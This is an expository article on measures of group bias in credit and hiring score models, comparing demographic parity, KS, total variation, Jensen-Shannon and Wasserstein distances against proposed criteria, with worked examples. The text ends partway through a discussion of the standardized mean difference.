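# What a good measure of model bias should satisfy, and which common measures fail

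## Scores, groups and the measures in common use

Lenders, insurers, employers and universities often use a statistical model to give each applicant a numerical score, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan or a predicted level of job performance. If the model tends to give different scores to two groups, say men and women, analysts usually want to know how large the difference is, and they summarise it in a single figure called a bias measure. Some measures compare the groups' average scores, some compare the share of each group that would pass a certain mark, and some compare the whole spread of scores. Different measures can give conflicting results for the same model, so researchers have also proposed criteria for choosing between them.

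"Bias" here means only that the model treats two groups differently, whatever the reason and whether or not the difference is unfair or unlawful.

### From a score to a decision

Credit has the longest record of this kind of testing. US law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about fifty years, and lenders have relied on scoring models for most of that time. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and found that lenders subject to these laws routinely test their models for discrimination, though the tests vary widely from firm to firm. Much of the testing is for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the lender intended. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from the regulation that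 implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although, as Black and colleagues point out, courts have consistently read the Act itself as prohibiting it.

A lender typically builds a score from its own past accounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the process in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual for credit card examiners. The text dates from 2007. The modeller takes a sample, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. Statistical analysis then identifies the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad. Each characteristic is worth some number of points, and an applicant's score is the total. The lender sets a cut-off, extends credit to applicants at or above it, and rejects the rest. A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more bad loans, so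 the choice depends on how much loss the lender will accept in return for growth. An employer who screens résumés with a model does much the same thing when deciding whom to interview.

Measuring bias at a single cut-off misses some of the ways banks use scores. According to the FDIC, a bank may set different cut-offs for different populations, or have staff review each applicant whose score falls in a middle band. It may combine two scores, which leaves a grey area where an applicant passes one cut-off and fails the other. It may move the cut-off later to keep losses on target. It may also use the score to set interest rates and credit limits, in which case every point can matter and no single cut-off captures the effect. Cut-offs can change outside banking too. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a college whose numbers of places and applicants change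 every year, and a doctor who adjusts the threshold for a diagnosis because of a patient's family history.

In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues at the lender Discover Financial Services explain that data scientists at financial firms generally choose a model before anyone has chosen a cut-off, and judge its accuracy across all possible cut-offs. The firms assess bias at the same stage, so they assess it on the whole score. A firm that has used one cut-off for years, and uses the score for nothing else, has much less reason to assess bias at other cut-offs.

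### Describing a group's scores

A group distribution is the distribution of scores within one group. Two functions describe it completely, and most of the measures below use one of them.

The first is the cumulative distribution function, or CDF. For any value t, the CDF F(t) is the share of the group that scores at or below t. *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a briefing from the consultancy Charles River Associates, gives an example in which 50% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 have credit scores of 600 or below. If higher scores are better, group 1 is better off at that point, because a smaller share of its members score 600 or below.

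The quantile function does the reverse. It takes a rank p between 0 and 1 and returns the score at that rank, F⁻¹(p), defined as the smallest score t for which F(t) is at least p. In CRA's example, 600 is the median of group 1 and the 70th percentile of group 2. We can therefore use CDFs to compare the share of each group at or below a given score, and quantile functions to compare the groups' scores at a given rank.

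With these in hand it is possible to say what "no difference between the groups" would mean. The most common answer is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence. For a yes-or-no decision it requires equal acceptance rates:

P(accept, given group 1) = P(accept, given group 2)

Demographic parity requires more when it is applied to scores. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source toolkit for assessing models, defines it as equal acceptance rates at every possible cut-off, which means that the two groups' scores have the same cumulative distribution function (CDF). *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that call this version "strong" demographic parity. The two versions differ greatly, because a model that gives two groups equal acceptance rates at one cut-off can give them very unequal rates at another.

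Demographic parity takes no account of what people later did. Equalized odds does. Write Y = 1 for applicants who would repay and Y = 0 for those who would default. Equalized odds requires

P(accept, given Y = y and group 1) = P(accept, given Y = y and group 2), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The case y = 1 is the true-positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the lender accepts. The case y = 0 is the false-positive rate, the share of bad borrowers whom it accepts. The Fairlearn guide misleadingly describes equalized odds as stricter than demographic parity, though neither condition implies the other. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 50 of 100 in another, and that a lender accepts 90% of the good borrowers and 10% of the bad ones in each group. Equalized odds holds exactly, but the lender accepts 72 + 2 = 74 people from the first group and 45 + 5 = 50 from the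 second, which is far from demographic parity.

In *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), demographic parity concerns the overall distribution of scores in each group, and equalized odds concerns the distribution among people with the same outcome. Most of the measures below can therefore be used for either condition. Comparing all the men with all the women measures a departure from demographic parity. Applying the same formula to the men and women who repaid, and then to those who defaulted, measures a departure from equalized odds. The first comparison is much more common in work on whole scores, and the definitions below assume it.

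### The measures

Let F and G be the CDFs of the two groups. Where scores take separate values, let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of the first and second group whose score is exactly x. (For continuous scores, densities replace shares and integrals replace sums.)

The threshold gap is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates at one cut-off t:

threshold gap at t = |F(t) − G(t)|

The formula works because a lender who accepts everyone above t accepts a share 1 − F(t) of the first group and 1 − G(t) of the second, and the 1s cancel. Whether people exactly at the cut-off pass is a convention, and it matters only when someone has exactly that score. Many papers write this measure as ΔDP. Kim and colleagues note that it is limited because it depends on one cut-off.

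The acceptance-rate ratio uses the same two rates and divides them:

acceptance-rate ratio at t = (1 − G(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Fair-lending reviewers use the term "adverse impact ratio" for the acceptance rate of one group, usually the protected one, divided by that of the other. In CRA's example, a cut-off score of 600 accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, for a ratio of 0.6. Some practitioners look harder at a model when the ratio drops below 0.8 or 0.9, though CRA adds that financial regulators have set no such limit. The "four-fifths rule" of US federal employment law also uses 0.8, but there a lower ratio is only initial evidence of discrimination, and Fairlearn warns that the rule is not valid elsewhere. The ratio can also make a disparity look larger or smaller than the difference in acceptance rates does. Rates of 50% and 30% differ by 20 percentage points and rates of 5% and 3%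 by only 2, but both pairs give a ratio of 0.6.

The mean difference compares the groups' average scores:

mean difference = |average score in group 1 − average score in group 2|

The difference in mean scores between groups is the most common measure in fair-lending reviews of whole scores, according to CRA, and Han and colleagues describe it as widely used in machine-learning research too. Reviewers often divide it by the standard deviation of the scores to get the standardized mean difference, which lets them compare models whose scores run on different scales. Some treat a standardized difference above 0.3 as large, but here too regulators have set no threshold.

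The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, or KS, is the largest threshold gap at any cut-off:

KS = the largest value of |F(t) − G(t)| over all t

The KS distance is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs on a graph. Banks already use KS tests for another purpose. The FDIC lists them among the common ways to check that a scoring model still works.

Total variation, or TV, takes the same idea further. KS considers only sets of the form "everyone at or below t". TV considers any set of scores whatever, including scattered ones, and reports the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in it. For scores with separate values, Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give a formula that avoids any search through the sets:

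TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

TV ranges from 0 to 1 and is never smaller than KS, because every set used to compute KS is also used to compute TV.

The next two measures come from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

KL divergence is the average information lost by using the second group's distribution in place of the first's. It is measured in bits with logarithms to base 2 and in nats with natural logarithms. KL is awkward as a bias measure for two reasons. Its value changes if the groups swap places, so each pair of groups has two values. It is also infinite, by the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su set out, whenever some members of the first group have a score that nobody in the second group has, and this happens easily with real scores.

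The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, repairs both features. Rather than compare the groups with each other, it compares each with their equal mixture m(x) = ½ p(x) + ½ q(x), and averages the results:

JS = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

The mixture contains every score that either group contains, so JS is always finite. Nielsen (2025), in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, gives its upper limit as log 2, which is 1 bit. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) adds that JS equals 1 bit exactly when the two distributions have no values in common. If a coin toss chooses one of the groups and an observer sees only the score of a random member of that group, JS is the average amount of information the score gives about which group was chosen, and at 1 bit the score always identifies the group.

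The last measure is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, W1, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine the first group's scores as a pile of earth and the second group's as the shape that the pile should take. A transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each score x to each score y, in such a way that the first pile ends up exactly as the second. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

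W1 = the smallest average of |x − y| over all transport plans

In plain terms, it is the average distance that scores must move to turn one group distribution into the other. A search through all possible plans sounds laborious, and for data with many dimensions it can be. Scores, though, lie on a line, and on a line the cheapest plan simply keeps everyone in order: the lowest score goes to the lowest, the median to the median, the highest to the highest. So the search disappears, and W1 becomes the gap between the two quantile functions, averaged over all ranks:

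W1 = ∫ |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)| dp, for p from 0 to 1

For two groups of equal size this amounts to sorting both lists, subtracting them entry by entry and averaging the results without their signs. A further form, which Miroshnikov and colleagues use to connect W1 with decisions, is the area between the two CDFs:

W1 = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt, over all t

The quantity inside that integral is the threshold gap, so W1 is the sum of the gaps at all possible cut-offs, while KS is only the largest gap.

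### A worked example

Take three groups of four people each, with scores that estimate the chance of repaying a loan, so that higher is better.

- Group A: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8
- Group B: 0.15, 0.35, 0.55, 0.75
- Group C: 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6

Each member of B scores 0.05 less than the member of A with the same rank. C has the same two middle scores as A, but its lowest score is 0.2 higher and its highest is 0.2 lower.

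At a cut-off of 0.5, two of the four people in each of the three groups pass, so every group has an acceptance rate of 0.5. The threshold gap is 0 and the acceptance-rate ratio is 1 for both comparisons, so a lender who looked only at this cut-off would see no difference between the groups.

B has a lower mean score than A and C. A's scores add up to 2.0 and B's to 1.8, so their means are 0.5 and 0.45 and the mean difference is 0.05. The standard deviation within each of these two groups is about 0.22, treating the four people as the whole group. The standardized mean difference is therefore also about 0.22, below the 0.3 that some reviewers would query. C's scores also add up to 2.0, so the mean difference between A and C is exactly 0.

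KS is the largest gap between two groups' CDFs. For A against B, a gap of 0.25 opens at 0.15, the lowest score in B, and closes at 0.2, the lowest score in A. The same thing happens at each of the next three pairs of scores, so KS is 0.25. For A against C, a gap of 0.25 opens at 0.2 and closes at 0.4, where each group has two people at or below that score. Another gap of 0.25 opens at 0.6, where all of C but only three of A's four members are at or below that score, and closes at 0.8, so KS is again 0.25.

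TV depends on which exact values the groups share. A and B share none. The set consisting of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 contains all of A and nobody from B, so their TV is 1, the maximum. A and C share the values 0.4 and 0.6. A quarter of A is at each of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while half of C is at 0.4 and half is at 0.6. The proportions differ by 0.25 at each of the four values, and TV is half the sum of these differences, or 0.5.

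Since A and B have no score in common, JS for that pair is 1 bit: any score at all reveals the group. For A and C the mixture has shares of 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125 at the same four values. Then

KL(A, mixture) = 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.125) + 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.375) ≈ 0.500 − 0.292 = 0.208

KL(C, mixture) = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.375) ≈ 0.415

and the average of the two is about 0.31 bits. In the coin-tossing version, a score of 0.2 or 0.8 can only have come from A, while a score of 0.4 or 0.6 makes C twice as likely as A. The observer learns something, but often not much. Plain KL would have been little use here. From A to C it is infinite, because nobody in C scores 0.2 or 0.8; from C to A it is 1 bit.

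W1 is the average distance scores move when the two lists are matched in sorted order. Between A and B the four moves are 0.05 each, so W1 is 0.05. Between A and C the moves are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2, so W1 is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. The order matters, because pairing A's two lowest scores with C's two at 0.6, and A's two highest with C's two at 0.4, would give an average move of 0.3. The area between the CDFs gives the same answers. The CDFs of A and B are 0.25 apart over four stretches of length 0.05, so the area is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Those of A and C are 0.25 apart over two stretches of length 0.2, so the area is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

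| Measure | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold gap at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptance-rate ratio at 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean difference | 0.05 | 0 |
| KS | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TV | 1 | 0.5 |
| JS | 1 bit | about 0.31 bits |
| W1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

These figures are all correct, but the measures differ on which group's scores are further from A's. Under JS, B is about three times as far from A as C is, and TV gives the same order. Under W1, C is twice as far from A as B is, and under KS the two are equally far. An analyst who used only the mean difference would report a small gap for B and none for C, even though a cut-off of 0.7 would let through one in four people from A and nobody from C.

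## The criteria that have been proposed

The measures in the worked example disagree because each depends on a different feature of the scores. Choosing between them requires deciding which features matter, and several groups of researchers have proposed lists of properties that a good measure should have.

### The five properties in FairCanary

Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, describe a system for monitoring a model after a company has put it to use. The system stores the model's scores as they arrive, compares the groups at regular intervals and alerts the developers when a gap passes a level they set in advance. At that stage nobody may know yet who repaid a loan or did well in a job, so the authors measure bias from the scores alone. They want the measure to have five properties:

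1. It should be in the units of the model's scores.
2. It should be zero only if the two group distributions are exactly the same.
3. It should be "continuous with respect to changes in the geometry of the distribution".
4. It should be "non-invariant with respect to monotone transformations", which means that it should respond when the scores change scale.
5. It should be bias-transforming, which means that a model that preserves the biases in its data should not satisfy it.

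They argue that the units show the extent of a problem before anyone has chosen a cut-off and, together with a meaningful zero, give practitioners a mental scale for the size of the bias. Their reason for continuity is less convincing. They write that it ensures the measure captures any change in the distribution, but a measure that always equals 0 is continuous and captures none. Continuity prevents jumps in the measure's value, but detecting differences requires the zero property.

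To illustrate the rescaling property, they say that if every score is multiplied by a constant k, the distance between the groups should depend on k. The only measure they say fails is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and only on this property. They do not test KS, TV or the mean difference against the list.

Only some of the criteria are their own. They credit continuity and rescaling to Miroshnikov and colleagues, and the bias-transforming property to a 2020 article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They cite no source for the units and zero properties, although both have counterparts in older work on inequality.

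### Earlier and rival criteria

Miroshnikov and colleagues say that the right measure depends on the context, but they argue for two properties, P1 and P2. P1 is continuity, which means that slight changes in the data should cause only slight changes in the measured bias. For example, if everyone in one group earns x and everyone in the other earns x + ε, the distance between the groups should shrink to zero as ε does. P2 is the rescaling property, which means that applying a continuous, strictly increasing transformation to the scores should change the distance unless the transformation only adds the same amount to every score.

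P2 is too strict if taken literally. If two groups have identical scores, the distance between them stays at 0 after any rescaling. The distance can also stay the same when the groups differ. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0 and everyone in the other scores 1, squaring the scores leaves W1 at 1. A workable version requires that, for every T other than a shift, the distance changes for at least one pair of group distributions. W1 meets this version.

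Han and colleagues propose two criteria, sufficiency and fidelity. Sufficiency requires a measure to be zero if and only if demographic parity holds, which matches the zero property in the FairCanary list. Fidelity requires the measure to keep its value under monotone transformations of the scores. They reason that each value should represent a particular level of unfairness, and that a change of scale alone should not alter the value.

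No measure can satisfy both fidelity and P2, because fidelity forbids the change that P2 requires. A measure can violate both, as the standardized mean difference does. Doubling every score leaves it unchanged, whatever the groups, so it violates P2. It also violates fidelity, because other rescalings do change it. Groups A and C from the worked example both average 0.5, but squaring every score gives them averages of 0.30 and 0.26, so the standardized mean difference is no longer zero.

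The formal definition of fidelity is stricter than the verbal one because it covers every invertible transformation, including those that change people's order. Monotone rescaling never changes KS, but reordering people can change it. For example, swapping the scores 0.2 and 0.6 wherever they occur leaves group A with the same set of scores and turns group C into 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4. KS between the two groups then rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while TV stays at 0.5.

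Han and colleagues recommend two measures. The first is the area between the groups' density curves, which is twice TV, and they prove that it meets both criteria. The second is the area between the CDFs, which is W1. They prove sufficiency and continuity for W1 but not invariance, and they acknowledge that their measures meet "all (or partial)" criteria. Franks and Miroshnikov, who also co-wrote P2, later accepted in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) that some applications may call for a measure that does not depend on the score distribution.

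The idea of a measure "in the units of the score" has a precise definition in research on optimization, which is used for decisions such as where to put public facilities. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*, Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) require positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number. They interpret this as giving the measure the same unit as the outcomes. They also require that the measure stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's outcome. Their measures describe inequality among individuals, but both requirements can also be applied to a comparison of two groups.

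| | Units of the score | Zero only at equality | Continuity | Under rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miroshnikov and colleagues | not listed | not listed | required | must change |
| Han and colleagues | not listed | required | not listed | must not change |
| Ghosh and colleagues | required | required | required | must change |
| Tsang and Shehadeh | required | required | required | must change in proportion |

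### Quantile Demographic Disparity

Ghosh and colleagues built a measure to fit their list. They call it Quantile Demographic Disparity, or QDD, and describe it as a version of W1. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort each group's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Cut each sorted list into the same number of bins, B, so that every bin holds an equal share of its group. With ten bins, the lowest-scoring tenth of each group goes into bin 1, the next tenth into bin 2, and so on.
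3. In each bin b, subtract one group's average score from the other's:

QDD_b = (average score of group 1 in bin b) − (average score of group 2 in bin b)

This produces B signed numbers rather than a single figure. The paper's only rule for combining bins is to take the maximum. The case study uses one bin, so nothing needs combining, and QDD is just the signed mean difference.

The case study uses a made-up model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 invented job seekers a day. On the second day, a simulated bug erases women's postgraduate degrees, lowering each affected woman's predicted salary by $20,000. QDD falls from an average of $156 to −$8,677. The size of that drop is puzzling because only a fifth of applicants have a postgraduate degree in the published settings, so the women's average should fall by about $4,000.

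The paper also tests the threshold gap and the acceptance-rate ratio at three cut-offs, and only the ratio at $200,000 would have set off an alarm. This is weak evidence against the threshold gap, because the gap has no conventional alarm level and the paper sets its own at 20 percentage points. At a cut-off of $100,000 the gap grew from about 1 point to 8, so a lower alarm level would have caught the bug.

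With one bin, QDD lacks the zero property, just as the mean difference does. The authors state that it has all five properties when there are as many bins as people in the sample, which presupposes groups of equal size. Whether that is right depends on how the bins combine. For groups A and C:

| Bins | Gaps, A minus C | Average with signs | Largest without signs | Average without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
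| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.2, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average of the signed gaps equals the mean difference for any number of bins. The maximum of the signed gaps can miss a disparity completely. If one person in group 1 scores below their counterpart and everyone else ties, one gap is negative and the rest are 0, so the maximum is 0. Taking absolute values first fixes this, but then one person can determine the result. In a group of 10,000, moving a single score by 0.6 can change the largest absolute gap by 0.6 but changes W1 by at most 0.00006, which makes the largest absolute gap hard to reconcile with continuity.

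Averaging the gaps without their signs is the rule that ties QDD to W1. Call this average D:

D = (1/B) × (|QDD_1| + |QDD_2| + … + |QDD_B|)

A group's average score in a bin is the average of its quantile function over the ranks in that bin. QDD_b is therefore the average of F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p) over the bin. Positive and negative differences within the bin can cancel, so |QDD_b| is never more than the average of |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)| over the same ranks. Averaging across all the bins gives

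D ≤ ∫ |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)| dp = W1

D falls short of W1 only because of bins where the difference changes sign. In such a bin the difference lies on both sides of zero, so it can never be larger than the amount by which the two quantile functions rise across the bin. Quantile functions never fall, so if scores run from 0 to 1, each group's rises add up to at most 1 over all the bins, and the two groups' to at most 2. Each bin carries a weight of 1/B in the average, and so

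W1 − D ≤ 2/B

The shortfall is at most 0.2 with 10 bins and at most 0.002 with 1,000. When the groups are the same size and each person has a bin, no cancellation is possible, so D equals W1. Under this rule, the paper's statement about the five properties is a statement about W1.

### How the criteria depend on each other

The properties in the FairCanary list overlap. A measure in the units of the score must double when every score doubles, just as a gap of $5,000 becomes one of $10,000. The units property therefore guarantees the part of the rescaling property that concerns multiplying by a constant. It also rules out fidelity, because doubling changes any measure that isn't 0.

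Two modest additional assumptions guarantee P2 in full: the measure ignores shifts, and it gives the same value if the groups trade places. Take two groups, one in which everyone scores a and another in which everyone scores b. Under these assumptions, the measure can depend only on the gap |a − b|. The units property then makes it proportional to that gap, so it equals c × |a − b| for some constant c, and the zero property makes c positive. A rescaling that leaves the measure unchanged for every such pair must therefore preserve the gap between every two scores, and the only increasing transformations that do so are shifts.

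The converse does not hold. The square of W1 is continuous, is zero only when the group distributions coincide, and changes when the scores are rescaled. But it quadruples when the scores double, so for predicted salaries it would be in squared dollars.

The zero property does not follow from the units, continuity and rescaling properties, because the mean difference has all three but is 0 for groups A and C. Continuity does not follow from the other three properties either. The largest gap between people of the same rank has the units, zero and rescaling properties, but it can jump when one person moves.

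Whether a measure is bias-transforming depends on which people the analyst compares, as well as on the formula. Suppose that 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay, and that a perfectly accurate model gives a score of 1 to those who would and 0 to those who would not. Any measure with the zero property, such as W1, is then above zero when applied to everyone in both groups, so it is bias-transforming. When applied only to people with the same outcome, as for equalized odds, the same formula gives 0 for the perfect model, so it is not bias-transforming.

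### More than one measure qualifies

Since QDD turns into W1 when the bins are fine enough, it is tempting to think that the criteria lead to W1 and nowhere else. They do not. Franks and Miroshnikov describe a whole family of bias measures that compare the two CDFs at each cut-off, assign a cost to the discrepancy and add up the costs. If the cost is the threshold gap, the result is W1. If it is the square of the gap, the result is the energy distance:

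energy distance = 2 ∫ [F(t) − G(t)]² dt, over all t

(Some authors use the name for the square root of this quantity, which would not be in the units of the score.)

The energy distance has the first four properties in the FairCanary list. It is in the units of the score, because the squared gap between the CDFs has no units and is integrated along the score scale. It is zero only if the two CDFs coincide. It is continuous, because two squared gaps differ by at most twice as much as the gaps themselves, so if one group's scores move by δ on average, the energy distance changes by at most 4δ. For two groups with a single score each, it equals 2|a − b|, so it has P2 by the same argument as before. Raising the gap to any other power above 1 gives another measure with these properties.

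These measures can rank disparities in opposite orders. In one case, everyone in the first group scores 0.5 and everyone in the second scores 0.6, so W1 is 0.1 and the energy distance is 0.2. In another case, everyone in the first group scores 0.5, while three quarters of the second group score 0.5 and the rest score 1, so W1 is 0.125 and the energy distance is 0.0625. The second case is worse by W1, but the first is much worse by the energy distance, because squaring gives less weight to gaps that affect only a small share of a group. The criteria don't determine whether a small difference for everybody is worse than a large difference for a few.

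Tsang and Shehadeh found a similar pattern in the class of measures they study. When there are two people, every measure in the class is a multiple of the gap between their outcomes, but with three or more, the measures can differ by more than a constant factor.

### Lists for classifiers and rankings

Yes-or-no decisions have no score scale, so the criteria proposed for them address other problems. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes eight properties that concern lopsided data, for instance when very few applicants default or when one group is very small. One is that a measure's range of likely values should not depend on how common the good outcome is. Another concerns how often a measure is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

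They generated all 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people by group, true outcome and decision, and computed six measures for each. They treated every possible table of results as equally likely, which they admit is a strong assumption. All six measures were affected by how common the good outcome was. The difference in acceptance rates, which is the threshold gap with a sign, did as well as any. It had five of the other properties and was undefined only when a group was empty. But Han and colleagues reject this measure, among others, because it can be zero when the score distributions differ.

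Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, list thirteen properties for measures of how fairly a ranked list treats two groups, and test eleven measures against them. Most have only some of the properties, and several established ones have just one. Three of the thirteen properties are directly relevant to the criteria for scores.

Boundedness requires a measure to have a fixed minimum and maximum, so that users can compare its values across different lists. A measure expressed in the same units as the scores cannot have a fixed maximum if the scores have no upper limit, as with predicted incomes.

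Invariance to linear transformation requires a measure to give the same result when the candidates' relevance scores are rescaled or a constant is added to them. This is consistent with P2, because the relevance scores describe how well each candidate suits the search, while the measure assesses the order of the list. Analysts often standardise relevance scores beforehand, and the authors do not want that step to affect the result.

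Distinguishability requires the measure to show which group is worse off, for example by its sign. W1, KS, TV and JS cannot do this. They are zero only when the two groups' distributions are the same, and a single continuous number with that property cannot also show which group is ahead. Suppose group 2 starts with lower scores than group 1 and gradually overtakes it, with its lower half rising first, so that the two distributions never coincide. A measure that starts negative, ends positive and changes continuously must pass through zero at some point, even though the groups still differ.

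## Reporting bias in the units of the score

A bias measure is in the units of the score if it passes two tests, which match the requirements that Tsang and Shehadeh set for measures of inequality: it must scale with the scores and ignore shifts. With M for the measure, X and Y for the two groups' scores, a for any positive number and c for any amount:

M(aX, aY) = a × M(X, Y)

M(X + c, Y + c) = M(X, Y)

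The first test covers changes of unit. If the scores switch from dollars to cents, a gap of $5,000 must become 500,000 cents. The test also covers real changes, such as when a model starts to predict twice as much income for everyone. The second test is needed because giving everyone a $2,000 bonus doesn't change the gaps between them.

*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka et al., 2017) uses a looser version of the first test. It calls a distance scale sensitive of order β if multiplying the scores by a multiplies the distance by at most a^β. Because this must hold for 1/a as well as for a, the distance is multiplied by exactly a^β. Only distances of order 1 are in the units of the score. The Wasserstein distance has order 1, the square root of the energy distance has order ½, and KL divergence is not scale sensitive.

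Multiplying the scores of groups A, B and C from the worked example by $100,000 turns them into predicted incomes. A's incomes are $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000, and each member of B has $5,000 less than the member of A with the same rank. W1 is $5,000 between A and B and $10,000 between A and C. JS, which is measured in bits of information about which group a person belongs to, is still 1 bit between A and B and 0.31 bits between A and C. If B's incomes were each $1 below A's, W1 would drop to $1, but JS would still be 1 bit because every income would still identify the group.

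### Two readings of W1

W1 has one formula that uses quantile functions and another that uses CDFs. They agree because both give the area between the two CDFs when these are drawn on one graph, with scores on the horizontal axis and shares of the group on the vertical axis.

Cut the region horizontally at height p. The slice runs from one group's score at rank p to the other group's score at the same rank, so its length is |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)|, which is a number of dollars. Now cut it vertically at score t. This slice has height |F(t) − G(t)|, which is a share of people. Adding up all the slices in either direction gives the area of the same region:

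∫ |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)| dp = ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

Both sets of slices cover the same points even where the CDFs jump. By the definition of the quantile function, F⁻¹(p) ≤ t exactly when p ≤ F(t), so t lies between the two groups' scores at rank p exactly when p lies between the groups' shares at score t.

On the horizontal reading, W1 is the average gap between people who hold the same rank in their own groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues liken the gap at a single rank to the difference between men's and women's median incomes, a common figure in social research. W1 makes that comparison at every rank and averages the results. The gap at one rank also has a meaning for a lender with a cut-off. Where both CDFs are continuous and rising, it is the amount by which the lender would have to move one group's cut-off to equalise the acceptance rates. (US lenders may not use protected characteristics in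 this way, so for them the figure only describes the gap.)

The vertical reading is simplest when scores lie between 0 and 1. Outside that interval the two CDFs are both 0 or both 1, so the gap between them is zero. The integral therefore covers only an interval of length 1, which makes it an average. As Franks and Miroshnikov point out, W1 is then the average acceptance-rate gap at a cut-off drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For the original scores of A and B, the W1 of 0.05 means an average gap of 5 percentage points.

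If scores have a different finite range, W1 can be read the same way after dividing it by the length of that range. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) proves this for demographic parity and for both halves of equalized odds. Its authors, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, point out that a firm often produces a score for others to apply, so it may not know the cut-off.

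But lenders don't choose cut-offs at random, so the vertical reading can make a serious disparity look trivial. Suppose that a model predicts the chance of default, that all its predictions are below 0.1, and that the groups' acceptance rates differ by an average of 20 percentage points over cut-offs from 0 to 0.1. W1 is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or an average gap of only 2 percentage points, because nine out of ten random cut-offs are above every score and treat everyone alike. Any cut-off a lender would realistically use is in the remaining tenth. Franks and Miroshnikov deal with this by weighting each cut-off by the chance that someone will use it, but the result is a share of people and no longer has the units of the score. The horizontal reading is less misleading here, because an average difference of 0.02 in predicted risk between people of equal rank in their groups is large when no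 prediction reaches 0.1.

Without the absolute-value signs, either integral gives the signed mean difference. For scores from 0 to 1, the mean difference is therefore also the average gap over random cut-offs, except that gaps favouring one group cancel gaps favouring the other.

### Which measures pass

The 2-Wasserstein distance, W2, is a close relative of W1. It squares the gaps between people of equal rank, averages the squares and takes the root:

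W2 = √( ∫ |F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p)|² dp )

The table applies the common measures to the three groups' predicted incomes.

| Measure | A against B | A against C | When all scores are multiplied by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | $5,000 | $0 | multiplied by a |
| W1 | $5,000 | $10,000 | multiplied by a |
| W2 | $5,000 | about $14,100 | multiplied by a |
| Squared W2 | 25 million square dollars | 200 million square dollars | multiplied by a² |
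| KS | 0.25 | 0.25 | unchanged |
| TV | 1 | 0.5 | unchanged |
| JS | 1 bit | about 0.31 bits | unchanged |
| Acceptance-rate ratio at $50,000 | 1 | 1 | unchanged if the cut-off moves too |
| Standardized mean difference | about 0.22 | 0 | unchanged |

Adding the same constant to every score, and to any cut-off, changes none of these measures. The mean difference, W1 and W2 also pass the first test, so they have the units of the score.

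Researchers often drop the root from W2 to avoid fractional exponents, as Bellemare and colleagues do in part of their analysis. This is harmless when training a model but awkward when reporting bias. Without the root, the score is in squared dollars, so the 200 million in the table becomes 200 when measured in thousands of dollars. The squared score is also eight times as large for C as for B, though the average gap between people of equal rank is only twice as large.

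KS is unitless because multiplying every score by a constant stretches both CDFs horizontally by the same factor without changing their heights. TV and JS are also unitless because they depend only on the share of each group at each value, and rescaling changes the values but not the shares.

The acceptance-rate ratio is harder to assess because a lender may keep its cut-off when the scores change. If all predicted incomes double and the cut-off stays at $50,000, A's acceptance rate rises to 75% and C's to 100%. This changes the ratio, but not in proportion to the scores.

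The standardized mean difference starts with a measure that has units and cancels them by dividing dollars by dollars. The divisor in Experian's *Fair Lending and Machine Learning Models* is the pooled standard deviation, a combined figure for the spread within the groups. For groups of equal size with standard deviations s₁ and s₂:

pooled standard deviation = √( ½ (s₁² + s₂²) )

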